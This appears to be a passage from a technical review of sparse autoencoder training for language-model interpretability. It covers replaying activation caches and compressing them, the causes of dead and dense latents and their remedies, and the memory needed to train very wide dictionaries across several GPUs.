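If an SAE sees each activation only once, the cache has to grow with the length of training. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, tested whether an SAE can train on a smaller cache several times instead. They separated two quantities that usually vary together: the number of unique activations, $U$, and the total number the SAE trains on, $N$, counting repeats.

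They trained 96 SAEs on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, one for each combination of four widths, three values of $N$ and eight values of $U$. The SAEs used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per token, here at 32. They scored each SAE by its explained variance, the share of the variation in new activations that the SAE reconstructs.

Very small caches did badly. With $N$ at 128 million, a dictionary of 16,000 latents explained 58.0% of the variance when trained on one million activations 128 times each, and 63.9% when trained on 128 million activations once each. Quality rose quickly as the cache grew and then levelled off. The table gives the smallest cache that came within half a percentage point of the best result, and the space it needs at two bytes per number.

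| Latents | Cache for N = 128 million | N = 640 million | N = 1.28 billion | Size of the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8 million | 20 million | 20 million | 0.16 TB |
| 32,000 | 16 million | 40 million | 40 million | 0.33 TB |
| 64,000 | 16 million | 80 million | 80 million | 0.66 TB |
| 128,000 | 16 million | 80 million | 160 million | 1.3 TB |

Storing all 1.28 billion activations would take about 10.5 TB, so replay cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 in the longest runs. For the three narrower dictionaries, doubling $N$ from 640 million to 1.28 billion did not increase the required cache. At 1.28 billion activations, the required cache doubled each time the dictionary width doubled.

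Koriagin and colleagues summarise these results in a formula adapted from work on training language models with limited text. It first converts the repeated activations into an equivalent number of fresh ones. If $R = N/U - 1$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right].$$

The constant $R^*$ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. When $R$ is much smaller than $R^*$, a repeat is almost as good as a fresh activation. When $R$ is much larger, further repeats add almost nothing. Explained variance (EV) for a dictionary of $D$ latents is then

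$$\text{EV} = E_\infty - A D^{-\alpha} - B N_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta}, \qquad R^* = c\,D^{-\gamma}.$$

$E_\infty$ is a ceiling, the second term is the loss from having too few latents, and the third is the loss from having too little data. The fitted values are $E_\infty = 0.760$, $A = 0.328$, $\alpha = 0.486$, $B = 0.440$, $\beta = 0.477$, $c = 103.3$ and $\gamma = 0.526$. They reproduce the measured results if $D$ is in thousands and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is in millions. In those units, $R^*$ is about 24 for the narrowest dictionary and 8 for the widest, so wide dictionaries benefit less from repeats.

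For example, 20 million activations seen 64 times by a dictionary of 16,000 latents are equivalent to about 460 million fresh ones. That is a little over a third of the 1.28 billion activations the SAE processes in total, but the formula predicts that reuse lowers explained variance by only 0.9 percentage points, because by then the SAE gains little from more data. The measured drop was under half a point. In half of the 12 combinations of width and training length, the formula gives a cache size one step larger than the experiments indicate is needed, which is an error on the safe side.

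The levelling off also appeared at two other layers of Llama, in three Qwen models, with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and on mathematical text and Python code. The mathematical text needed 80 million unique activations and the Python code needed 40 million. Scores for automatically written latent descriptions stayed high throughout, but they came close to their best only with caches two to four times as large as the table recommends, at all three widths tested.

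Explained variance may not reveal the loss of rare features. An SAE can't learn a feature that is missing from the cache, however many times the cache is replayed. If a feature appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens and the tokens are independent, the chance that a cache of size $U$ misses it is $(1-p)^U$. A feature that appears once in 10 million tokens has about a 14% chance of being absent from a cache of 20 million, and if present, it appears only about twice. Such a feature has almost no effect on the average variance explained, and the test set of one million tokens would probably not include it. Teams that study rare and dangerous behaviour should therefore use larger caches than the table suggests, or add text in which the behaviour is common.

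Koriagin and colleagues also ran each setting only once, so they have no estimate of random variation. The full set of experiments covers one layer of one model at one sparsity. Training stopped at 1.28 billion tokens, whereas *Gemma Scope* used 4 to 16 billion. If the required cache kept doubling each time the width doubled, a million latents would need about 1.3 billion unique activations, but nobody has tested this.

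The group also did not measure running time, but they give a formula for the ideal saving in computation. For a site halfway through Gemma 2 9B, the formula and the operation counts from the first section imply that training a dictionary of 16,384 latents with 32 passes over a replayed cache takes about a tenth of the computation of training on fresh activations. With a million latents and 8 passes, the cache saves only about 15%, because most of the computation goes into training the dictionary.

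### Storing each number in fewer bits

A cache also shrinks if each number takes up less space. The usual starting point is fp32, which uses 32 bits per number. Two other common formats, fp16 and bf16, use 16 bits. Quantisation goes further by rounding each number to one of a small set of evenly spaced levels, which int8 stores in 8 bits and int4 in 4. A lossless compressor such as zstd can then shrink the result further.

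*CLT-Forge* quantizes activations to int8 and then compresses them with zstd. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) need activations from every layer, so caches grow quickly even for small models. Draye and colleagues report that compression reduced the cache for 300 million tokens from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from about 20 TB to about 4 TB. They also give a compression ratio of at most 3.6, which would leave about 5.5 TB, so the two figures don't quite agree. LZ4 writes faster than zstd but saves less space.

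Draye and colleagues reported a 12.5% reconstruction error from int8 compression but did not say how they measured it. They trained working CLTs with the library but did not test whether compression changed the latents the CLTs learned.

In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) tested activation compression for SAEs. He saved 20 million activations from layer 6 of GPT-2 in fp32, made compressed copies in various formats and compared the results in two ways.

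- In the frozen-SAE test, he trained one SAE on the original cache, ran it on a compressed copy and checked whether each latent was still active on the same tokens and to the same degree.
- In the retraining test, he trained a new SAE on the compressed copy and counted how many of the original latents it had learned again. A latent counted as kept if some latent in the new SAE had activity that correlated with it above 0.9 on new text.

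Both tests covered only the latents active on more than one token in a thousand, about 40% of the dictionary. In the retraining test, the new SAE used the same random seed as the original and was trained on the same tokens in the same order, so only the compression differed.

Compression looks almost harmless in the frozen-SAE test, where fp16 kept 100% of the latents. In the retraining test, it kept only 60.6%.

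### A new random seed as the measuring floor

The 60.6% figure is hard to interpret on its own because SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learn partly different latents, as Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025. Yeung therefore measured a ceiling and a floor. For the ceiling, he retrained on the same data with the same seed, which reproduced every latent. For the floor, he retrained on the uncompressed data with a new seed, which kept only 23.0% of the latents, so a format that scores below that loses more latents than changing the seed does.

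| Change before retraining | Bytes per token | Latents kept | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,072 | 100% | 13.55% |
| fp16 | 1,536 | 60.6% | 13.55% |
| int8 | 772 | 46.6% | 13.56% |
| int4, standardised and rotated | 388 | 37.7% | 13.59% |
| New random seed (the floor) | 3,072 | 23.0% | – |
| Simple int4 | 388 | 15.6% | 19.68% |
| Reduced from 768 to 256 numbers by PCA | 512 | 7.8% | 36.40% |

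Simple int4 quantization fails because a few channels (positions in the activation vector) have much larger values than the rest. It uses one scale for each vector, set by the largest value. Suppose that value is 70 and the others are between −3 and 3. Int4 has seven levels on each side of zero, so the levels are 10 apart, and all the others round to zero.

Standardising the channels before rounding brings them into a similar range. The program subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It stores each channel's mean and standard deviation once for the whole cache, so the file stays the same size. Standardising raised the share of latents kept from 15.6% to about 38%. Yeung also tried mixing the channels with a random rotation, a trick from work on running compressed models, but it made no detectable difference.

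A cache that shrinks a lot under lossless compression may be a warning sign that most values have rounded to zero, since repeated values compress well. In Yeung's tests, zstd made the simple int4 files 2.65 times smaller but the standardised ones only 1.28 times smaller.

Methods that shorten the vector did worst. PCA, which keeps the directions with the most variation, left 7.8% of the latents, and projection onto random directions left 2.8%. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) projects activations from image generators to 1,024 numbers when caching them, and keeps only one denoising step in six and a subset of the tokens. For SAE training, dropping tokens is probably much safer than shortening the vectors. Koriagin and colleagues' results suggest that an SAE can do without many of its tokens, but it can't learn a direction that the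 projection has removed.

### Why reconstruction error misses the damage

Engineers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations. In Yeung's tests, this measure hardly changed while the latents changed a great deal. An SAE trained on the fp16 cache left 13.55% of the variance unexplained and kept 60.6% of the original latents. One trained on an int4 cache that stores the 16 largest channels in fp16 left 13.61% unexplained but kept only 37.6% of the latents.

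Many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, because different sets of directions can add up to almost the same vector. Reconstruction error measures only the sum of the active latents, so it doesn't show whether a new SAE has learned the same latents as the old one. It does detect severe damage, as the figures for simple int4 and PCA show.

The frozen-SAE test misses the change for a different reason. A frozen SAE's directions are fixed, so a small error in the data only slightly changes how active each latent is. During training, a small error can make the SAE learn a different dictionary. The frozen test is still the right one for a team that only wants to run a finished SAE over a compressed cache.

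Training was sensitive to changes much smaller than those from rounding. Yeung changed one value in a million by the smallest amount that fp32 allows, and the new SAE kept only 70.5% of the original latents. In one run, the SAE lost about as many latents when he made a tiny change to only the first batch as when he made the same change to every batch. When he made the change halfway through training instead, the SAE kept 99.9%. This suggests that most of the SAE's latents are set early in training.

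Much of the loss from fp16 is therefore probably ordinary instability, which almost any change to the data would trigger. Two further results support this. Yeung identified 774 latents that reappeared with every seed he tried. Retraining on fp16 kept 95.7% of these, standardised and rotated int4 kept 88.8%, and simple int4 kept 58.9%. The latents lost with the mild formats are therefore mostly ones that a new seed might also lose. He also removed individual latents from GPT-2's activations, then removed their closest matches in a retrained SAE, and compared the effects on GPT-2's predictions. The effects agreed for 38.7% of latents after standardised int4 and 23.0% after a new seed, close to the shares from the correlation test.

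If a latent reappears when the SAE is retrained with a new seed, that is useful evidence about the latent, but it doesn't prove that the language model uses the corresponding feature. Latents that look interpretable can also fail to reappear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights and found that their latents could score well in automatic interpretation tests even though they did not reappear across seeds.

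### How far the compression results carry

Yeung repeated the main comparisons on two layers of Pythia-1.4B. The formats ranked in the same order, but the percentages differed. Simple int4 kept 2.8% of the latents at one layer and 0.8% at the other, against floors of 15.7% and 18.4%.

These experiments used two models that are tiny by current standards and three sites, all in the residual stream. The main GPT-2 runs trained on only 33 million tokens, counting repeats. With ten times as much training, the floor rose from 23.0% to 42.3%, and the advantage of good formats over a new seed shrank. Fp16 fell from 2.63 to 1.20 times the floor, and standardised and rotated int4 fell from 1.63 to 1.09 times. Simple int4 stayed at about 16%.

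The results are also much less clear for JumpReLU, the type of SAE in both *Gemma Scope* releases. fp16 kept 26.4% of the latents and standardised and rotated int4 kept 26.1%, both only slightly above a floor of about 24%. JumpReLU training was so unstable at this scale that the test could hardly distinguish between good formats. A team training large JumpReLU SAEs would have to measure its own floor, and Yeung's full calibration takes four extra training runs.

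The precision of the language model's own arithmetic also matters. Many teams run the model in bf16 to save time and memory. In Yeung's tests, this was 2.21 times as fast as fp32, but it changed slightly more latents than storing fp32 activations in a good 8-bit format. With three times as much training, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. If the model already runs in bf16, storing its activations in bf16 loses no further precision, and storing them in fp32 only doubles the size of the cache.

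Compression barely sped up training, which on an A100 GPU was at most 1.09 times as fast from a standardised int4 cache as from an fp32 one. Training from int4 was slower than from fp32 when the CPU decompressed the activations, so Yeung recommends decompressing on the GPU. A compressed cache does help if the disks are slow, because training at full speed required reading about 367 MB per second from the fp32 cache and about 48 MB per second from the int4 cache.

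Yeung also found that using the saved space to store more text did not improve the SAE. He trained one SAE on 20 million tokens stored in fp16 and another on 79 million stored in standardised int4, which take up the same space. Each run used about 98 million training tokens, counting repeats, and the two SAEs agreed equally well with SAEs trained on fresh, uncompressed text. This fits Koriagin and colleagues' finding that a dictionary of 16,000 latents needs only about 8 million unique activations for a run of similar length.

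Replay can therefore save far more space than compression and is probably the better one to try first. The dictionary of 16,384 latents in the first section needed 29 TB for 4 billion activations at two bytes per number. Koriagin and colleagues needed 20 million unique activations at that width. If twice that number were enough here, the cache would take up about 290 GB and fit on a single drive. Standardised int4 would reduce it to about 70 GB, but this would have little practical benefit and might harm the latents. Compression is more useful for very wide dictionaries, which need more unique activations, and for CLTs, which need activations from every layer.

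## Preventing dead latents

A dead latent is one that is no longer active on any token. It adds nothing to the dictionary but takes as much compute to train as any other latent, because the encoder has to compute a value for every latent to determine which ones are active. Templeton and colleagues found that about 65% of the 34 million latents in their widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead by the end of training, leaving about 12 million in use.

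### Why a dead latent stays dead

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in the weight would change the loss. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the reconstruction error on one token, and let $w_i$ be the row of the encoder that produces latent $i$. While the latent is active, the gradients of the squared error are

$$\frac{\partial \|e\|^2}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,e, \qquad \frac{\partial \|e\|^2}{\partial w_i} = -2\,(d_i \cdot e)\,x.$$

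If the latent is inactive on that token, $z_i$ is zero, so the first gradient is zero. The second is also zero, because a small change in $w_i$ would still leave the latent inactive. This does no harm if the latent is active on other tokens, since those still update its weights. But a latent that is inactive on every token gets no gradient, so its weights don't change.

The L1 penalty can push a latent into this state. It adds a constant $\lambda$ to the gradient for $z_i$, so training strengthens the latent on a token only if $2\,d_i \cdot e$ is greater than $\lambda$. Early in training, many latents have directions that worsen the reconstruction about as often as they improve it, so with the penalty added, training tends to weaken them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for February 2024 describes this as a constant struggle, in which the penalty kills latents before they find a useful direction.

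TopK has no penalty, but a latent still has to be among the $k$ largest on some token to get a gradient. With $k = 64$, the average latent is active on 0.4% of tokens in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, but on only 0.006% in a dictionary of a million. Latents in wider dictionaries therefore get gradients less often on average, which is probably one reason more of them die.

### How engineers count dead latents

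Templeton et al. and Gao et al. both count a latent as dead if it has not been active over 10 million tokens. The number of latents counted as dead depends on this window. If a latent is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens and the tokens are independent, the chance that it stays inactive for $N$ tokens is about $e^{-pN}$. A latent that is active once in 10 million tokens on average has an 82% chance of appearing dead over 2 million tokens, a 37% chance over 10 million and almost no chance over 100 million.

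A short window therefore counts some rare but working latents as dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite that uses artificial data, found that the latents it had flagged as dead were still occasionally active, but much less often than its window required. With a long window, a latent can be dead for a long time before the training code detects it. The delay in training steps also depends on the batch size. Ten million tokens is about 2,400 steps with batches of 4,096 tokens, but 76 with the batches of 131,072 that Gao and colleagues used.

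### Resampling from badly reconstructed inputs

Anthropic introduced the first widely used remedy, resampling, in 2023 for its SAEs on a one-layer model. Resampling gives each dead latent new weights copied from an activation that the dictionary reconstructs badly.

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every latent that has been inactive for the last 12,500 steps (about 100 million tokens).
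2. Measure the current loss on 819,200 activations.
3. For each dead latent, pick one of these activations at random, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Scale that activation to length one and use it as the latent's new decoder direction.
5. Point the latent's encoder row the same way, with a fifth of the average length of the live latents' rows, and set its encoder bias to zero.
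6. Clear the optimiser's stored averages for the weights that have changed.

An activation with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be picked, so most new latents start at the activations the dictionary reconstructs worst. Each new latent has a short encoder row, so it activates only weakly at first and disturbs the other latents less. The team still saw sudden jumps in the loss, and training diverged if they resampled too often.

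Choosing inputs by their loss is important to the method. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, a LessWrong post, compared this with giving dead latents fresh random weights in dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. Random weights preserved much less of the language model's performance. Raising the learning rate gradually after each resampling also helped, but less.

### Ghost gradients

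Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024 reported that, even with resampling, more than half the latents in very large SAEs could be dead, and proposed a method called ghost grads. It runs the SAE a second time on each batch using only the dead latents, defined as those inactive for 2 million tokens. In this pass an exponential function replaces the ReLU. The exponential's output and slope are always positive, so every dead latent gets a gradient.

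The training code then scales the dead latents' combined output to half the length of the reconstruction error and measures the distance between the two. It rescales this distance to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss and adds it to the total loss, which pushes the dead latents towards the part of the input that the live ones fail to reconstruct. This method often left no dead latents, but it roughly doubled the computation.

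Later results for ghost grads were less promising. In February, the team reported that a bug had caused every latent to be treated as dead at the start of training, and that fixing it made the loss worse. Ghost grads had also made little difference on larger models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for March 2024 reported that other changes and bug fixes had removed the benefit of several earlier training improvements.

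### Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2024 gave a new training recipe that uses neither resampling nor ghost grads. It initializes the encoder to the transpose of the decoder, so each latent starts out reading from the direction it writes to. Gao and colleagues arrived at the same method at about the same time.

This helps because of the gradient at the start of training, when the reconstruction is close to zero and the error $e$ is therefore close to $x$. A latent is active when $w_i \cdot x$ is positive, and if $d_i$ points the same way as $w_i$, then $d_i \cdot e$ is positive too. The latent improves the reconstruction from the first step, so training tends to strengthen it. If the two directions were random and independent, this would happen only about half the time. Training can later change the two matrices separately.

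Anthropic's recipe also starts $\lambda$ at zero and raises it to its full value over the first 5% of training, so that latents can learn useful directions before the penalty takes full effect. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, and the team could train dictionaries of several million latents without problems. But when Templeton and colleagues used the same recipe on Claude 3 Sonnet, 35% of the latents were dead at a width of 4 million.

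### TopK's auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues combined transpose initialisation with an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which is a simpler relative of ghost grads. It takes the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest values on each token and trains them to predict the error that the live latents leave:

$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z_{\text{dead}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

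Here $z_{\text{dead}}$ contains only the selected dead latents. Dead latents don't have to outrank live ones to be selected, so they can get a gradient on every token. Once one becomes useful enough to reach the ordinary top $k$, it counts as live again.

The usual value of $\alpha$ is 1/32. For $k_{\text{aux}}$, Gao and colleagues choose a power of two close to half the width of the activation, which is 512 for GPT-2 small and would be 2,048 for the Gemma 2 9B site with 3,584 numbers. They found training not very sensitive to either setting. The loss adds only about 10% to the computation because it reuses values the encoder has already computed. At large scale it occasionally produced an invalid number, so their code sets the loss to zero when that happens.

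The table lists the main figures from 2024 for the share of latents that were dead. Most teams now use later methods, so these figures show how large the problem was and how much the first remedies helped.

| Model and activation function | Latents | Remedies | Dead | Still in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, ReLU | 1 million | transpose, L1 warm-up | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, ReLU | 4 million | transpose, L1 warm-up | 35% | 2.7 million |
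| Claude 3 Sonnet, ReLU | 34 million | transpose, L1 warm-up | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-2 small, TopK | 2 million | none | up to 90% | 0.2 million |
| GPT-4, TopK | 16 million | transpose, AuxK | 7% | 15 million |

The 90% figure comes from a much smaller model and a narrower dictionary, because Gao and colleagues did not train the 16-million-latent dictionary without the remedies. Even so, GPT-4's dictionary had more latents in use than Anthropic's, which was twice as wide. This doesn't prove TopK was the reason, because the two companies used different models and amounts of data. In Gao and colleagues' comparisons, ReLU dictionaries with resampling or an L1 warm-up also had about as few dead latents as TopK ones.

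AuxK has also worked well outside language modelling. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on text embeddings from Google's Gemini, which represent a whole passage as one vector. AuxK reduced the share of dead latents from 29% to 0.4% at $k = 64$, and from 14% to 2% at $k = 128$.

The auxiliary loss is less reliable when very few latents are active. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found that sparser SAEs took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some never revived them all. In *SynthSAEBench*, the number of dead latents rose at an L0 of 15 despite the auxiliary loss. The rise was largest in Matryoshka SAEs, which train a series of smaller dictionaries inside a large one. A version of the auxiliary loss designed for that structure left fewer dead latents and produced better dictionaries.

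### JumpReLU and the pre-activation loss

A JumpReLU latent can die because its values fall or because its learned threshold rises. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2025, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues describe a recipe with three defences against this.

The first is an extra loss term that applies to inactive latents. If $a_i$ is the latent's value before the threshold $\theta_i$, the term is

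$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - a_i)\,\|d_i\|_2, \qquad \lambda_P = 3 \times 10^{-6}.$$

The pre-act loss is zero for an active latent and grows as $a_i$ falls below the threshold, so it pushes every inactive latent back towards activity. The formula in Anthropic's note uses the latent's output instead of $a_i$. That output is zero whenever the latent is inactive, so the term would act only on the threshold, but the name "pre-act loss" suggests that the team meant $a_i$. The constant is tiny because the term applies to nearly every latent on every token. If 100 of a million latents are active, it applies to the other 999,900.

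The second defence is to start training with far more active latents than needed. The team uses a sample of the data to set each latent's encoder bias so that the latent is active on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of tokens, where $m$ is the number of latents. About 10,000 latents are then active on each token, regardless of dictionary size. In a dictionary of a million, each latent starts out active on 1% of tokens.

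The third is to raise the sparsity penalty from zero over the entire run instead of over only the first 5%. The team also lets JumpReLU's approximate gradient reach all the weights, so a latent just below its threshold can still learn. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used that gradient only for the thresholds.

The team called the loss term extremely helpful and thought the bias setting was important, but did not test each choice separately. People outside Anthropic were slow to adopt the recipe. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* recommends it to people who have given up on JumpReLU, and notes that Anthropic announced it without code or benchmarks. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the documentation for a popular training library, still describes JumpReLU as possibly the best design but harder to train.

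### Annealing the sparsity

All these warm-ups are forms of annealing, in which training starts with many active latents and gradually reduces their number to the intended L0. Most latents get frequent gradients early in training, so they can learn useful directions before sparsity restricts them.

Engineers increase sparsity during training by raising $\lambda$ when they use an L1 or JumpReLU penalty. With TopK, they can lower $k$ directly. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, starting at $k = 512$ makes the average latent active on 3.1% of tokens, eight times as often as at $k = 64$. The open-source library Sparsify offers a schedule that lowers $k$ linearly.

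For *Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind raised the penalty over the first 50,000 steps, or about 205 million tokens. It also replaced the usual penalty on the number of active latents with one that has a target, $L_0^\star$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\left(L_0 - L_0^\star\right)^2.$$

An ordinary sparsity penalty always pushes L0 down, so the engineer has to find a $\lambda$ at which L0 settles at the target. This penalty pushes L0 toward the target from either side.

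When Google DeepMind trained dictionaries that cover several layers, it built their starting weights from SAEs it had already trained on single layers. Together, these SAEs had more active latents than the team wanted. Cutting the number at once could have destabilised training, so the team set the target number of active latents high and lowered it over 50,000 steps.

### Activations that are far from zero

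More recent work shows that on some models most latents are dead before training starts, whereas the remedies so far treat dead latents as a problem that arises during training. For *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with the same settings on many models. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

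The difference comes from the average activation, $\mu$. In some models a few entries of the activation vector are large and nearly the same on every input, so $\mu$ is far from zero. A latent's value before the ReLU then has a constant part and a part that varies:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu).$$

No input can activate a latent whose constant part is large and negative, while a latent whose constant part is large and positive is active on every input. With TopK, the $k$ latents with the largest constant parts are active on every input, and the rest stay inactive.

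Simon and colleagues measure the offset by $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|s\|$, where $s$ is the vector of standard deviations of the entries. For a freshly initialised SAE and a sample of 100,000 activations, they derive the share of latents that are always negative as

$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is almost zero at $\gamma = 1$, about 20% at $\gamma = 5$, and approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows. Their formula for TopK gives about 94% at $\gamma = 5$ if 64 of 8,192 latents are active. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial dead share was 0.82 for always-negative latents and 0.89 for those that never reach the top $k$.

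Some of these latents revive during training, even though they get no gradient of their own. Latents that are positive but outranked usually revive within about 200,000 steps, as the live latents weaken. Latents that are always negative can revive only if a shared bias changes. In these SAEs, as in many others, the encoder first subtracts the decoder bias from the activation, so the offset disappears once that bias reaches $\mu$. After 2 million steps, the bias had covered about 90% of the distance to $\mu$ at $\gamma = 20$, but only 50% to 70% at $\gamma \geq 30$.

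AuxK doesn't speed this up, because it also applies a ReLU and so gives no gradient to a latent whose value is negative. It mainly prevents more latents from dying, which explains why it helps some models but not others. On one layer of ESM3, a protein model, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without AuxK and about 25% with it.

Setting the decoder bias to the centre of the data before training removes the problem, and the share of dead latents on that layer stayed near zero. Simon and colleagues use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to a sample of activations, because it is less sensitive to extreme values than the mean. The revived latents were also useful. A centred dictionary of 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred dictionary of 8,192.

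Anthropic used this initialisation in 2023 and Gao and colleagues kept it, but Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 recipes and *Gemma Scope 2* start the decoder bias at zero. The choice may matter little for language models, since Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried. The offset is also unlikely to explain Anthropic's 65% dead latents, because all three Sonnet dictionaries used the same layer and so had the same $\mu$, yet only 2% of latents died in the narrowest.

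### Activations that fill only part of the space

Another cause, which does affect language models, is that activations spread unevenly over the available directions. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) measured this spread and found that the outputs of attention blocks effectively used about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In a published set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, the sites that used fewer dimensions also had more dead latents. A latent that starts in a random direction points partly along dimensions that the activations hardly use, so its values stay small.

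Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, finds the directions in which a sample of activations varies most. It projects the random decoder directions onto the subspace they span and sets the encoder to the decoder's transpose. They combined this with SparseAdam, a version of the Adam optimiser that updates only the weights that have a gradient at that step. For a million-latent SAE on attention outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, the two changes together reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%.

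In extreme cases, centring and careful initialisation may not be enough. In Evo 1, a DNA model, 4 of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance. Simon and colleagues found that about 58% of latents were still dead after centring and training. They fixed this by rescaling the activations so that every direction had equal variance.

### Latents that are active too often

Training can also produce dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, often more than 10%. They are hard to label because the texts that activate them have little in common. Anthropic encountered them in early 2024 when it tried a penalty based on the tanh function, which acts like an L1 penalty on weak activations but levels off for strong ones. The SAEs reconstructed better at the same L0 but were much harder to interpret, which the team traced to latents that were active very often. The team could not remove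 these latents by adjusting the penalty.

Penalizing the number of active latents (L0) does little to discourage latents that are active on every token. Such a latent adds only 1 to an L0 of 100, however strongly it activates, and may improve the reconstruction more than a hundred rare latents would. An L1 penalty would increase with the strength of its activation on every token.

*Gemma Scope 2* therefore adds a second penalty aimed at high-frequency latents. A latent's frequency is the share of tokens in a batch on which it is active, and JumpReLU's approximate gradient can lower that share the same way it lowers L0. An aggressive version of this penalty removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens, measured over about 51 million tokens. High-frequency latents are much easier to detect during training than dead ones, because a single batch is enough to estimate their frequency.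 In a batch of 4,096 tokens, a latent with a frequency of 10% is active about 410 times.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that dense latents reflect real features of the language model. If so, penalizing them doesn't remove the information they carry from the activations, so the SAE has to spread it over many rarer latents or leave it in the reconstruction error. Google DeepMind found that frequent latents were only slightly less interpretable than rare ones. The penalty makes sense for a dictionary that people will browse, but a team that wants to account for everything in the activations should probably compare SAEs trained with and without it.

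### What is standard and what still needs tuning

Transpose initialisation and a sparsity warm-up are now standard for SAEs, and an auxiliary loss is standard for TopK SAEs. The published constants for these methods are a reasonable starting point for a dictionary of up to about a million latents on a language model's residual stream. Centring the decoder bias adds no overhead during training and should be standard too.

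The learning rate still needs tuning. Simon and colleagues found that a high rate can kill latents even if none are dead at the start. Gao and colleagues found that the highest usable rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of latents, so a dictionary 16 times as wide needs about a quarter of the rate. The initial weights can also need adjusting. In practical notes on training SAEs, Stevens describes a method that blends real activations into them. Anthropic suggests a setting of 0.8 for SAEs but 0.4 for a type of multi-layer dictionary, and Stevens concludes from this that no single value suits every case.

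A training recipe that works at one site can also fail at another in the same model. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a new type of SAE whose training collapsed at one site in SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, where the activations had an unusually wide range. The cause was that resampling gave dead latents new weights but kept their old learned thresholds. Every run that also reset the thresholds stayed stable, while all the others became at least partly unstable. The initial thresholds also needed separate tuning for each site.

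Engineers can check for some of these problems before training by calculating $\gamma$ and measuring how many directions the activations use. Both checks need only a sample of activations and take far less time than a failed run. Very wide or very sparse dictionaries are harder to check in advance because many of their latents die during training, so engineers still have to run trials and track the share of dead latents throughout.

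## Training one dictionary across many GPUs

Training a very wide dictionary can also take more memory than a single GPU has. Training takes several times as much memory as storing the finished dictionary, so a dictionary that fits on one GPU may still be too large to train there.

### When one GPU is enough

Engineers usually train SAEs with Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every parameter. In fp32, each parameter takes 16 bytes during training: four for its value, four for its gradient and four for each average. The dictionary of 16,384 latents from the first section has 117 million parameters, so it takes about 1.9 GB. A dictionary of a million latents at the same site would take about 120 GB, which is more than an 80 GB GPU can hold.

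The GPU also has to store the encoder's output for every latent on every token of the batch, which adds about 17 GB for a million latents and 4,096 tokens. An 80 GB GPU can therefore handle at most roughly 600,000 latents at this site, or about twice that with 16-bit numbers.

Training time can become a limit before memory does. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at half its top speed for 16-bit numbers. At that rate, training the small dictionary on 4 billion tokens takes about an hour and a half. Training a dictionary with a million latents on 16 billion tokens, the settings Lieberum and colleagues used for their widest dictionaries, would take about 17 days.

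If each dictionary fits on one GPU, a team training several can put each on its own GPU, and the GPUs don't need to exchange data. Splitting a single dictionary across GPUs is worthwhile only if it doesn't fit on one or would take too long to train on one.

### Data parallelism

In data parallelism, every GPU holds a complete copy of the dictionary and processes a different part of the batch. The GPUs then average their gradients with an all-reduce, so every copy gets the same update. This speeds up training but doesn't reduce the memory each GPU needs for parameters, so it can't train a dictionary that is too large for one GPU.

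Exchanging the gradients can also take longer than computing them. Both times grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so which takes longer depends mainly on how many tokens each GPU processes per step. By a rough estimate for H100s with fp32 gradients, computation takes longer than the exchange above about 1,500 tokens per GPU within one machine, and above about 13,000 between machines with a 400 Gbps connection for each GPU. A batch of 4,096 tokens split across eight GPUs gives each one only 512, so the exchange would take longer even within one machine.

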